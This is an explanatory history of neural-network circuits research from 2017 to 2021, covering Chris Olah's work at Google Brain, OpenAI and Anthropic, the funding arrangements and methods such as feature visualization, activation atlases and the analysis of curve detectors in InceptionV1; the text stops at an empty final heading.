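# Who paid for neural network circuits research, 2017 to 2021: Google Brain, OpenAI and Anthropic

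## What is circuits research, and who employed the people who did it?

Circuits research is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out, connection by connection, what a trained neural network computes. A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples, such as naming the object in a photograph. Engineers write the procedure by which it learns, but the rules it learns exist only as a very large collection of numbers. Circuits researchers try to turn those numbers into rules that a person can read.

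Most of the work called circuits research between 2017 and 2021 came from a small group around the researcher Chris Olah. Olah worked first at Google Brain, which was Google's deep-learning research group at the time, then at OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic, which he founded with other former OpenAI employees. The circuits program is the research that he and his collaborators did in those years, from a 2017 article on visualizing neurons to a first paper on language models in December 2021.

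Olah usually explains the aim of circuits research by comparing neural networks with ordinary software. A programmer writes source code, and a compiler turns it into a binary, a file of machine instructions that people can hardly read. Training a neural network produces something like the binary directly, without any source code. Olah (2023) told an audience of safety researchers in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* that the goal is to recover something like source code from the numbers that training produces. He thought this was probably harder than reverse engineering the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, but still possible.

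### Neurons, weights, features and circuits

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. A neuron receives a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the total. In the image networks that Olah's group studied, a total below zero becomes zero:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the outputs of earlier neurons, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant that sets how large the weighted sum of those outputs must be before the neuron responds. Activity in an earlier neuron raises the later neuron's output if the weight between them is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights and constants to improve the network's answers. The neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes in the picture's pixels, and the last gives the network's answer about what the picture shows.

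A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve or a dog's head, that a neuron or a combination of neurons responds to. Neurons in early layers tend to respond to simple features like edges, while some in later layers respond to wheels or floppy ears. A circuit is a group of features and the weights connecting them that together carry out a recognisable computation.

Until 2021 the group worked mainly on one network, InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google had made public. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of slides from his time at OpenAI, Olah put its size at about 10,000 neurons. That is tiny compared with a modern language model, but far more than one person can examine in a few months. Because the network was public, people could study it without working at Google.

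### A car detector with invented numbers

A small example shows what it means to read a rule off the weights. Suppose a network contains three kinds of neuron, which respond to car windows, painted car bodies and wheels. A later neuron receives outputs from all three kinds at the top, middle and bottom of one patch of the picture. The numbers below are invented.

| Earlier neuron responds to | Weight at top | Weight in middle | Weight at bottom |
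|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Car body | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Wheels | −2 | 0 | +2 |

In this example, the constant b is −4, and each earlier neuron outputs 1 where its feature is present and 0 where it is absent. A photograph of a car with windows at the top, the body in the middle and wheels at the bottom gives 2 + 2 + 2 − 4 = 2, so the neuron responds. If the car is upside down, the wheels at the top contribute −2, the body +2 and the windows at the bottom −2. Adding the constant gives −6, so the output is zero. A shop window with a bicycle parked under it gives 2 + 2 − 4 = 0, so the output is again zero.

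The table alone is enough to find the rule, which is to respond when windows sit above a car body and wheels sit below it, and to count a part in the wrong place as evidence against a car. We can also use the rule to predict mistakes. If the shop window is so large and clear that the window neuron outputs 3 instead of 1, the sum becomes 6 + 2 − 4 = 4, a stronger response than the real car produced. We can test the rule by changing the bottom weight for wheels from +2 to 0. The photograph of the car should then give 2 + 2 − 4 = 0, and if the neuron still responded to the car, our reading of the circuit would be wrong.

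The real case is similar but more complicated. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron in a middle-to-late layer of InceptionV1 that responds to cars, with positive weights from window detectors at the top of its patch and from wheel detectors at the bottom. The positions form a finer grid, five by five in some places, and the network applies the same grid of weights at every location in the picture. Each neuron also has many small weights from other neurons, and the group did not know what many of these were for.

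A weight of +2 means nothing unless the table's left-hand column identifies the neuron it comes from, so the researchers first had to find out what the earlier neurons responded to. They collected photographs that made a neuron respond strongly. They also used feature visualization, in which a computer starts from random noise and adjusts the image step by step until the neuron responds strongly. Olah treats the resulting image as a kind of variable name, meaning a helpful label that is some evidence of what the neuron does but well short of proof.

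Some neurons respond to several different things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and pointed out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. In the car circuit, the network has a clean car neuron in one layer, then spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. The group explained this with the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by sharing neurons among them. Sharing does little harm to the network as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture, but it makes the weights much harder for a person to read.

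### The three claims of *Zoom In*

*Zoom In* appeared on 10 March 2020 in Distill, an online journal that Olah had co-founded. It was the first article in the Circuits thread, a series on InceptionV1 that ran until April 2021 and reported the group's detailed experiments. *Zoom In* bases its argument on three claims.

The first claim is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and can be rigorously studied and understood. Olah and colleagues define a feature as a direction, a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer, with a single neuron as the simplest case. The definition allows for polysemantic neurons, since a feature that no single neuron isolates may still correspond to a combination of them. Researchers disagreed about the claim in 2020. Some had argued that image networks respond mostly to texture, or that the neurons people can interpret matter less than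 those they cannot. Olah and colleagues responded with a close study of a few cases and with their impression, after thousands of hours of looking at neurons, that the typical one is understandable.

The second claim is that weights join features into circuits, and that people can understand these too. This claim was the more original one, because researchers already studied individual neurons but few had tried to interpret the weights between them beyond the first layer, where the inputs are pixels. The researchers had expected a mess but reported finding order, often with a visible symmetry. However, they chose their examples as illustrations, and we can't tell from a handful of tidy circuits in one network how much of that network is tidy.

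Universality, the third claim, holds that similar features and circuits recur across different networks and tasks. "Zoom In" calls its evidence for this anecdotal. The researchers had found detectors for curves, and for boundaries between fine and coarse patterns, in several image networks besides InceptionV1, but they had not yet made the systematic comparison that the claim needs. If universality holds, a careful study of one old public network would produce something like a catalogue that others can reuse. Otherwise, "Zoom In" says, researchers would have to concentrate on a few networks of special importance to society and hope that these stop changing every year.

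The group presented all three claims as speculative. They noted that Theodor Schwann, a founder of cell theory, also made three claims about cells in 1839, and that the third was badly wrong. They also described their own claims as partly advice on how to study networks. In an August 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah called the belief that people can understand networks with enough effort "a big bet" that most others were not making.

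### Saliency maps and a new name

Most people who tried to explain image networks at the time instead used saliency maps, which are copies of the input picture with the influential pixels highlighted. In a common version, the researcher calculates how much the network's score for "car" would change if each pixel changed slightly, and colours the pixels accordingly. The method is quick and works on the whole network at once.

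For a photograph of a car, such a map might highlight the wheels and the windows. A viewer would learn where in this picture the evidence was, but not whether the network needs the wheels to be underneath. In the invented example, the weights determine the answer for every picture, including ones nobody has tried. However, Olah and colleagues conceded that a statement about a circuit covers far less than a statement about the behaviour of a whole network, and they could only hope that enough small statements would one day add up to a large one.

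By 2020 several research teams had also published doubts about the reliability of saliency maps. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the vocabulary, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) report that Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods, and has confirmed this more than once. They trace the term's first public use to the Circuits thread. In 2021, after Olah and others had moved to Anthropic, it was explicitly defined as the attempt to reverse engineer the detailed computations of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

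The term "mechanistic interpretability" has since broadened. Saphra and Wiegreffe count four current uses, the broadest of which covers all interpretability research on AI, including that of a separate community that was already studying language models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the term to the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour, and they find forerunners as far back as the 1980s. The circuits program was one strand of mechanistic interpretability in today's sense, with few people in it and an unusually strong commitment to reading weights by hand. A history of who paid for the program therefore covers only part of the field's funding.

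### Lab patronage, and the dates

That commitment made the work awkward to fund. It took thousands of hours of close inspection, mostly of a network that was already several years old, and it did not make any product better. There was also no agreed way to judge the results, so a funder would have had little basis for comparing Olah's plan with a competing one. *Zoom In* compares interpretability to a science before its first paradigm, when researchers do not yet agree on what to study, which methods to use or how to evaluate results.

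The group worked under lab patronage, in which a company paid the researchers' salaries and provided computers and colleagues, and the researchers largely chose the question. A project grant instead pays for work that the applicant has described beforehand, usually for a fixed term, and the applicant must find the workplace and often the equipment elsewhere. A university post can offer as much freedom as a company job, and for longer if it is permanent, but it normally brings teaching duties, and its holder often has to win grants to pay for students and computing. Lab patronage spares the researcher most of these obligations, but it lasts only while the company's managers remain willing to support the work.

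In 2012 Olah won a Thiel Fellowship, which was close to a pure grant. The investor Peter Thiel's program for young people pursuing their own projects outside university gave him $100,000 and let him work on whatever he liked for two years, but it did not place him in a research group. He had no American visa and stayed in Canada, where he spent roughly the first year on 3D printers before turning to machine learning. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said the money had mattered less than the approval it signalled to the adults around him.

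The table gives the period he spent with each employer and the main publications of the circuits program.

| Employer | Olah's years there | Main publications |
|---|---|---|
| Google Brain | 2014 or 2015 to 2018 | *Feature Visualization* (2017); *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (March 2018) |
| OpenAI | 2018 to December 2020 | *Activation Atlas* (March 2019, jointly with Google); *Zoom In* (March 2020) and the rest of the Circuits thread (to April 2021) |
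| Anthropic | 2021 onward | First paper on transformer circuits (December 2021) |

The date Olah started at Google is the least certain. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in the Fortune profile *Who is Chris Olah?*, writes that he worked there for three years from 2015. The 80,000 Hours host introduced him as having spent four years at Google Brain, and Olah said "five-ish" and then "maybe six". Five or six years before 2018 would be 2012 or 2013, which hardly fits the rest of his account. After the year of 3D printing, he studied for six months to a year with Michael Nielsen, who was writing a textbook on neural networks, and only then began to approach research labs. A start in 2014 fits that sequence best. The latest possible year is 2015, because he worked at Google on DeepDream, software for making dreamlike images, which the company released that year. He was an intern for the first two years.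 Whether he started in 2014 or 2015, he was at Google well before the circuits program began in 2017.

Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) signed their announcement of 6 March 2018, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, as members of Google Brain, so Olah moved to OpenAI after that date. Quiroz-Gutierrez dates Olah's time at OpenAI from the same year. Olah founded and led the Clarity team there, the company's interpretability group.

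Olah left OpenAI in December 2020. On 29 December, OpenAI (2020) announced that its research chief, Dario Amodei, was leaving and that "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" would join him in a new project. OpenAI did not name Olah, but a commenter in the forum thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* noted that he had announced his own departure on Twitter, and the 80,000 Hours host also said he left that month. The last articles of the Circuits thread therefore came out after its leader had left the company that had paid for most of the work.

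Olah and his five co-authors on *Zoom In* all gave OpenAI as their affiliation. One of them, Shan Carter, was still a software engineer at Google a year earlier, when *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, 2019) announced a joint project between Google and OpenAI.

It is clear from the record that the companies paid for circuits research, but it is harder to establish whether the research needed them. Universities or grant-makers might have supported the same work if the companies had not, or other people might have continued it after Olah and his colleagues moved. However, the approach may have been so unfashionable, and so dependent on the skills of a few people, that it would have ended when their jobs did.

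## How did the work begin at Google Brain?

Olah came to Google Brain as an intern, without a degree, after giving a talk at the company. He had left university a few years earlier to attend the trial of a fellow member of a Toronto technology club, whom the police had wrongly accused of making bombs. The Thiel Fellowship then funded him for two years, and he told worried adults that he could always go back to university afterwards.

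### From the fellowship to an internship

Olah began the fellowship by working on free design software for 3D printers. In 2012 or 2013 he described the project over dinner to Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell. They had met through Olah's friend Dario Amodei, then a graduate student. Karnofsky said that the software did not seem valuable but that Olah was learning useful skills. Olah's main collaborator also dropped out. Meanwhile, Michael Nielsen was running seminars in Toronto to try out material for his textbook. In 2012 a network built by Alex Krizhevsky and others had beaten older methods of image recognition by a wide margin, and the field was about to grow quickly.

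Nielsen taught Olah much as a supervisor teaches a doctoral student. Olah then wrote to research groups asking to visit, and spent about a week on one email to Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal who had advertised for doctoral students. Though Olah had no first degree, he told 80,000 Hours, he won a place but did not take it up. He went to Google instead, where Jeff Dean, one of the founders of Google Brain, had offered him an internship after the talk.

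Olah was an intern for two years and then took a full-time research post. Google Brain had about 30 members at the time. He helped a little with TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks, and with networks that generate images, but he spent most of his time trying to find out what networks were doing inside. Many of his early attempts did not work very well. Among the very few other people thinking about the question then, he named Matthew Zeiler, who more or less stopped, and Alexander Mordvintsev, who became a close collaborator.

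In the companion interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah compared neural networks to an unknown program found on the internet in 2012 that could do things no programmer knew how to write code for. He thought everybody would rush to reverse engineer such a program. He worried about the safety of neural networks, but admitted he was also motivated by curiosity.

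Olah's blog made him better known than his early research did. His tutorial on LSTMs, a type of network for text and other sequences, attracted several million readers. Olah thought that for a while he may have been the best person in the world at combining machine learning and drawing, without being exceptional at either. He co-founded the journal Distill to give explanations and interactive diagrams the standing of academic papers. 80,000 Hours dates the journal to 2018, but in 2016 it published an article he co-wrote. Some people thought it was corrupt for the founders to publish there, and other researchers stood in as editors for the group's own articles.

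### DeepDream

Feature visualization grew out of DeepDream, which Mordvintsev, an engineer at Google in Zurich, began as a side project. His team kept spam and pornography out of search results. Miller recounts in *DeepDream* that studying the inside of neural networks was not part of Mordvintsev's job, but Google let its engineers spend up to a fifth of their time on other projects related to the company. In the early hours of 18 May 2015, he wrote a program that altered photographs according to what a network detected in them. He posted the results on an internal website, and colleagues in California passed them around. Olah heard him give a talk and dropped his other work to join the project.

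DeepDream repeatedly changes a photograph to strengthen whatever the neurons in one layer of a network already respond to. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the first change makes it more birdlike, the bird neurons then respond more strongly, and after many rounds there is a detailed bird in the sky. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka announced the method on 18 June 2015 in *Inceptionism*, which Olah signed as a "Software Engineering Intern".

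They also started from random noise and used the network to generate pictures of named objects. The pictures of dumbbells came out with muscular arms attached. Perhaps the training photographs never showed a dumbbell without somebody lifting it, and the network had learned the arm as part of the object. A test of the network's accuracy might never reveal this mistake, since photographs of dumbbells usually include an arm.

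DeepDream's images were popular for a month or two, and psychologists wrote to ask about their resemblance to hallucinations. Olah later said the attention had not helped the research much because the group did not yet understand what it had found. He compared DeepDream to a distorted piece of glass held up before the microscope was invented. DeepDream amplified a whole layer at once, so it could not show what any one neuron responded to.

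### How feature visualization works

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, applied the technique to individual neurons and published pictures for every feature detector in InceptionV1. The technique changes the picture while keeping the network's weights fixed, the reverse of ordinary training.

Let x be the picture, written as a list of pixel values, and let a(x) be the output of the chosen neuron. The aim is to find the x that makes a(x) as large as possible. The computer starts from random noise and calculates the gradient, a list that gives, for each pixel, how fast the neuron's output would rise if that pixel's value rose slightly. It then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the output, which is why the procedure is called gradient ascent:

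new x = x + ε · ∂a(x)/∂x

The constant ε sets the size of the step. Suppose a neuron had only two pixels as input, and its output were 2x₁ − x₂. If both pixels start at 0.5, the output is 0.5. The gradient is +2 for the first pixel and −1 for the second, so with ε = 0.1 the pixels become 0.7 and 0.4, and the output rises to 1.0. A deep network's gradient changes as the picture changes, so the computer must recalculate it at every step. Most of the pictures in the article took 2,560 steps and used a refined rule that adjusts the step size.

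The same procedure also works for other targets. InceptionV1 applies each detector at every position in the picture, so let a(i, j, c) be the output of detector c at position (i, j).

| Target | Quantity to increase |
|---|---|
| One neuron | a(i, j, c) |
| One detector at all positions | sum of a(i, j, c) over i and j |
| A whole layer, as in DeepDream | sum of a(i, j, c)² over i, j and c |
| A class such as "dumbbell" | the network's score for the class, before it converts scores into probabilities |

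When the target was a class, the researchers avoided using probabilities because the easiest way to make one class more probable is often to make the others less probable, which reveals little about the class itself.

Gradient ascent alone fills the picture with fine speckle that excites the neuron strongly but means nothing to a person. The group did not fully understand why, though part of the cause seems to be that the steps where a network shrinks the picture leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Researchers therefore constrain the picture, and *Feature Visualization* sorts the constraints into three families.

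Penalties on fine detail, such as blurring the picture after each step, remove speckle but also weaken real edges. Learned models of what photographs look like give the most realistic results, but then nobody can be sure whether a dog's ear in the picture came from the neuron or from the model of photographs. The remaining family demands that the neuron still respond after small random changes to the picture. In effect, the computer maximises an average:

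average of a(T(x)) over random small transformations T

Here T shifts the picture by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5 per cent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again. Speckle that depends on exact alignment with the pixel grid loses its effect, while a curve or an ear survives. Olah and his co-authors relied mostly on this constraint. The constraint assumes little about what the picture should contain, so the features that appear are more likely to come from the network.

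The group's main technical addition was to have the computer describe the picture as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, rescaled so that the fine waves no longer grew faster than the broad ones. The pictures improved considerably and appeared sooner. The group could not tell whether the change only sped up the search or also acted as a constraint, though it did reduce speckle when they switched the other constraints off.

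A picture made this way can still mislead. One neuron's picture showed eyes and downward curves, as if it detected the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then made several pictures at once, using a method that favoured differences between them. Some had no eyes, and one had upward curves, which suggested that the neuron responded mainly to fur. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Another neuron was polysemantic, and its pictures showed cats, foxes and cars. The group concluded that single neurons might be the wrong unit for understanding a network.

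Little of the basic method was new in 2017. The article credits Dumitru Erhan and colleagues at the University of Montreal with the core idea, in 2009, and lists nine further steps by others and by Google's own engineers. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues had already used constrained gradient ascent and shown the results beside the photographs that activated each neuron most strongly. Mordvintsev had introduced the random shifts in 2015, and he wrote the code used for all the 2017 experiments. Olah wrote most of the text, and he and Mordvintsev worked out why Mordvintsev's earlier trick for smoothing the gradient worked so well. Google Brain thus improved a method that university researchers had started, and applied it to an entire network.

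### *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* and *Activation Atlas*

A picture of what excites a neuron leaves open what the rest of the network does with the neuron's output. Olah and Satyanarayan named this as the gap in the 2017 work when they announced *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* in March 2018. The new article combined feature visualization with attribution, a family of methods that estimate how much each part of a network contributed to an answer. For a given photograph, a neuron's contribution to the score for a class was:

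contribution = neuron's output × rate at which the class score rises with that output

With a picture attached to each neuron, a researcher could see that a detector for floppy ears had fired on a photograph of a puppy and had raised the score for "Labrador retriever". InceptionV1 has too many neurons to inspect one at a time, so the team also used a computer to combine neurons that fired together into a few groups. The computer had to form new groups for every photograph.

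These estimates came close to the weights, but researchers did not read the weights themselves. In the invented car detector, wheels at the bottom of the patch have a weight of +2 and wheels at the top have a weight of −2. On a photograph of an upright car, the bottom wheel neuron outputs 1 and contributes 1 × 2 = 2, while the top wheel neuron outputs 0 and contributes nothing. A researcher who looked only at upright cars would never learn that wheels at the top count against a car, but would see it at once by reading the weights.

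Attribution between distant layers was also weak because it treats a complicated relationship as linear. Olah and Satyanarayan conceded that recent work had found many attribution methods unreliable, but they argued that the method was sound between neighbouring layers, where the relationship is close to a weighted sum. The circuits work later studied these connections, but in 2018 the group still examined them one photograph at a time.

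*Activation Atlas*, published on 6 March 2019, used a million photographs instead of one. For each photograph, Carter and his co-authors recorded the outputs of all the detectors in one layer at one random position. A program then arranged the records on a flat map so that similar ones were close together. The researchers divided the map into cells, averaged the records in each cell and used feature visualization to draw a picture of the average. In a middle layer of InceptionV1, the map has animal heads in one region and fruit sorted by colour in another.

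The maps also let the group predict mistakes. The region for "great white shark" included something like a baseball, apparently because the network used the same detector for a baseball's red stitching and a shark's teeth and pink mouth. When the researchers pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network called it a great white shark. They tried ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each, and the network switched to the intended answer about two times in five. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* reports that a patch of noodles made the network label frying pans as woks 45 per cent of the time, and that other patches worked up to 93 per cent of the time.

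A correct prediction is stronger evidence than a convincing picture, but the researchers tested only one network and warned that not every comparison between classes reveals a weakness.

An atlas shows which combinations of features occur in a layer but not how the network builds them. In a middle layer, for example, the map for "fireboat" shows windows, cranes and water in separate places, but not which weights later join them into a fireboat. Carter and his co-authors acknowledged that an atlas built from sampled outputs loses information about how individual neurons combine, and that they had no way to link one layer's map to the next. Olah and colleagues first announced in March 2020, in the subtitle of *Zoom In*, that they had found meaningful algorithms in the weights themselves.

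### The co-authors and their freedom

The people behind these articles came from several parts of Google and from outside it.

| Co-author | Employer | Main part in the work |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander Mordvintsev | Google in Zurich, on the search-filtering team in 2015 | DeepDream, the code for the 2017 experiments, the first demonstrations behind the 2018 article |
| Ludwig Schubert | Google, then OpenAI by March 2019 | Software, the catalogue of InceptionV1's detectors, tests of the 2019 patches |
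| Arvind Satyanarayan | Google Brain, as a visiting researcher | Most of the final interfaces in 2018, and much of the text |
| Shan Carter | Google AI, the company's research division, in 2019 | Most of the text and experiments of *Activation Atlas* |
| Ian Johnson | Google | Interface for neuron groups in 2018, the original inspiration for the atlas |
| Zan Armstrong | Google | Interactive diagrams for the atlas |
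| Katherine Ye | Carnegie Mellon University | Early prototypes for the 2018 article |

The researchers seem to have had a lot of freedom. Mordvintsev made his discovery outside his assigned job, and Olah, still an intern, was able to drop his other projects to pursue it. Google also let the group publish its methods in full and give away Lucid, the software that produced the pictures, with notebooks that ran in a web browser. In the 2018 article, Olah and Satyanarayan thanked Dean and Greg Corrado, another founder of Google Brain, for a "supportive environment". Authors rarely criticize their managers in acknowledgements, but Olah said much the same three years later, when he no longer worked for them.

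Olah did not have his own group at Google. He told 80,000 Hours that after a few years there he had a much stronger and "very idiosyncratic" idea of how interpretability research should proceed, and wanted to build a team around it. He also wanted to practise open-notebook science, sharing research while it is under way. He talked at length with his manager and Dean, who both supported him, and they all agreed that Google "probably wasn't the best place" for the plan. He moved to OpenAI and set up the team there.

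Olah did not say why Google was the wrong place. His managers may have had no positions to give him, or Google's rules may have made it hard to publish unfinished work, but he did not describe being refused either. The group had already released so much that a general ban on openness cannot be the reason. Amodei mentions the move in *The Urgency of Interpretability* but gives no reason for it. He was at OpenAI by 2018, and the 2018 article thanks him, among others, for conversations about interpretability and safety. Their friendship may have made OpenAI an obvious place to go, but neither man says so in these accounts.

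## What did the OpenAI Clarity team achieve between 2018 and 2021?

At OpenAI, Olah got the team he had wanted at Google, though it stayed small. When he presented its work at a computer-vision conference in June 2020, he listed four colleagues on the Clarity team: Ludwig Schubert, who had also worked at Google, Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov. He also listed eight friends at other organisations, six of whom had worked on the articles from the Google years. *Zoom In* had listed one of the six, Shan Carter, as an OpenAI employee three months earlier. Chelsea Voss, also at OpenAI, had become a co-author by December.

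After the Google articles had shown what neurons respond to, the Clarity team read computations directly from the weights. *Zoom In* credits Olah with making the first attempts in 2018 and building several of the tools. Goh then found a recurring pattern in which negative weights make a neuron more specialised. Cammarata extended the work to larger and deeper circuits and studied curves in detail, while Schubert analysed the detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse patterns. Petrov, Carter, Schubert and Cammarata built the software behind the research.

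### Why they stayed with one network

InceptionV1 was about five years old when the team did much of this work, and better image classifiers were available. Olah told the conference that nobody understood any non-trivial neural network. He thought that showing it was possible to understand even one, however much effort it took, would "profoundly change dialogue around neural networks". InceptionV1 was the obvious candidate because the group had already put so much work into it.

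The method also made it hard to switch to another network. Each neuron the team identified made the weights connecting it to other neurons easier to interpret, and in a new network the team would have had to identify neurons from scratch. The team concentrated on the first few layers, which it called early vision, because the circuits there are short and easy to trace back to the pixels.

By June 2020, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80 per cent of those in early vision. The team had sorted all 1,056 neurons in the first five layers into families, such as lines, curves, colour contrasts and fur. If Olah meant those five layers by early vision, the team understood about 850 neurons there and about a quarter of the remaining 9,000.

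These figures are the team's own judgement, based on months of study for some early-layer neurons and a few minutes for others. The team considered some of its families real groupings and others just convenient ones. Still, nobody had gone through a network of this size neuron by neuron before, and the later experiments started from the catalogue.

### How do you show that a neuron detects curves?

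The team's most thorough work was on ten neurons in one early layer. All ten respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, but each responds most strongly to a different orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose to study them in *Curve Detectors* partly to address sceptics. Most researchers accepted that networks have edge detectors in their first layer, but many doubted reports of detectors for ears or faces. Curves are only slightly more complex than edges, and a computer can draw them in any shape and size for an experiment.

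The researchers began with feature visualization. Every picture they produced for these neurons contained curves, even when they optimized the pictures to differ from one another. However, these pictures show only what activates a neuron most, so they could miss a weaker response to something other than curves.

They therefore looked at one neuron's full range of responses to photographs from ImageNet, the collection Google had used to train InceptionV1. The neuron's output was above zero in only 11 per cent of cases. The strongest responses came from clean curves in the right orientation, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Straight lines tended to give a weighted sum near zero. The most negative sums came from curves turned more than 45 degrees from the right orientation.

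Many of the photographs with the strongest responses showed clocks, so the neuron might have been detecting clocks. The researchers checked this with attribution, which gives exact contributions between neighbouring layers. Pictures made from these contributions showed the curves in the photographs. This is good evidence against the clock explanation, although a picture assembled largely from earlier line and curve detectors would tend to contain lines and curves anyway.

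Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing how the neuron had responded to them, into four groups: curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and pictures without a curve. The groups matched different levels of response well. But after hundreds of pictures he began to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was there. The contributions suggested that many pictures he had labelled as having no curve did contain subtle ones.

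There was a more awkward result. Because strong responses are so rare, most of the photographs that counted as curves were ones to which the neuron responded weakly or not at all. The researchers blamed this at least partly on labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves. They argued that it was more useful to weight each level of response by its size:

importance of a response level = output at that level × how often it occurs

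A neuron's rare strong responses can matter more to the rest of the network than its common weak ones. If a neuron outputs 1 on ninety photographs and 50 on two, the weak responses add up to 90 and the strong ones to 100, so the strong ones matter slightly more. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the real neuron's output. The researchers thought the rest came from labelling errors and from noisy pictures that wrongly set the neuron off. That may be right, but 55 per cent is not a high figure for a neuron that is supposed to detect only curves, and this part of the case depends on their explanation for the other 45 per cent.

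The experiments with rotated pictures were more convincing. The researchers took photographs that excited one curve detector and turned them gradually. As its response faded, the detector for the next orientation began to respond, and so on around the circle. Neuroscientists use similar graphs of response against orientation, called tuning curves, to study cells in the visual cortex. The researchers' graph had gaps at some orientations, which other neurons that respond to two orientations at once help to fill.

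Photographs do not come with a label for the radius or angle of each curve, so the team also tested the neurons on curves it drew itself. Simple drawings produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. The neurons responded to a wide range of radii, and it made little difference what colour the shape was or whether it was filled in. Sharp angles produced some response when one side lined up with part of the curve a neuron detects, and the response grew steadily as the researchers rounded the corner.

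These drawings also showed that changes in a curve too small for a person to notice could move the neurons' response by several standard deviations. The neurons do detect curves, but less reliably than a person does, and someone could probably find many ways to fool them.

### Building a curve from lines

The circuits program aimed to describe a neuron's behaviour and explain how the network produces it. In InceptionV1, edge detectors in the first layers feed line detectors, which feed small, early curve detectors. The ten full curve detectors combine the outputs of the line detectors and early curve detectors.

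As with the car detector, the weights between two neurons form a small grid, here five by five. Olah and colleagues found that when an early curve detector connects to a full one with the same orientation, strong positive weights form the shape of the curve. At each point along the arc, the full detector responds to a piece of curve that runs in the right direction. Connections from early curve detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc.

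The pattern repeats for each orientation, with the grid turned to match. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, write this symmetry as an equation:

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

Here W(a → b) is the weight from neuron a to neuron b, and T replaces a neuron with its rotated copy. Rotating both neurons by the same amount leaves the weight between them unchanged. The equation holds only approximately in a trained network, but it means that someone who understands the circuit for one orientation largely understands it for all ten.

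A simplified example shows how somebody could use this knowledge to write the weights by hand. Take a detector for an arch, and consider only three positions along it. On the left the arch rises at 45 degrees, in the middle it is flat, and on the right it falls at 45 degrees. An easy rule for the weights is:

weight = cos(2 × (angle of the line − angle of the arch at that position))

The rule gives +1 to a line that follows the arch, −1 to a line at right angles to it and 0 to a line halfway between.

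| Earlier neuron responds to | Weight on the left | Weight in the middle | Weight on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising line | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Flat line | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Falling line | −1 | 0 | +1 |

With a constant of −1, an arch gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2. Flat lines in all three positions give 0 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. An upside-down arch, which falls on the left and rises on the right, gives −1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = −2, so the output is zero. To make the next of ten detectors, we turn the whole arch by 36 degrees and apply the rule again.

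The team did something similar on a much larger scale. Olah wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, starting with edges and ending with curves, without copying the values from the trained network. Cammarata expanded this version for publication. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the handmade neurons with the trained ones on drawn curves of many radii and orientations, and the two sets responded in roughly the same way.

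Rebuilding the curve detector by hand was probably the team's best single result. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, and a few pages of explanation were enough for a person to build a working substitute. A wrong explanation of the weights would be unlikely to produce a curve detector, so this was a harder test than giving a plausible interpretation of a picture of a neuron. The handmade version worked less well across different colours and textures, so the explanation covered the main computation but left out some of what the trained neurons do.

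### Removing a dog-head detector

Curve detectors are close to the network's input. The team also wanted to know whether it could understand the part of InceptionV1 that recognises animals, which is important for classifying ImageNet images because the dataset includes more than a hundred kinds of dog.

Olah and colleagues found that the network recognises a dog's head through two mirrored pathways over three layers, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right, rather than by responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Each pathway has negative weights to the other, which sharpens the difference between them. The network then combines the pathways into neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way. Some intermediate neurons respond to a head joined to a neck, and their weights for the head are positive only on the correct side.

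If this reading is right, damaging the right-facing pathway should mainly make the network worse at recognizing right-facing animals. Olah reported at the June 2020 conference that when the team removed the detector for a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

The experiment tests causation because the researchers changed one part of the network and observed the effect on its answers. It also tests a specific prediction, since a detector that responded to fur, for instance, should have mattered just as much for animals facing left. But Olah's slides give no error rates for either direction, so we can't tell how much of the recognition depends on this detector. *Zoom In* had promised a full article on the dog circuit, including a test of the team's theory by editing the weights, but none appeared in the thread.

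### The rest of the Circuits thread

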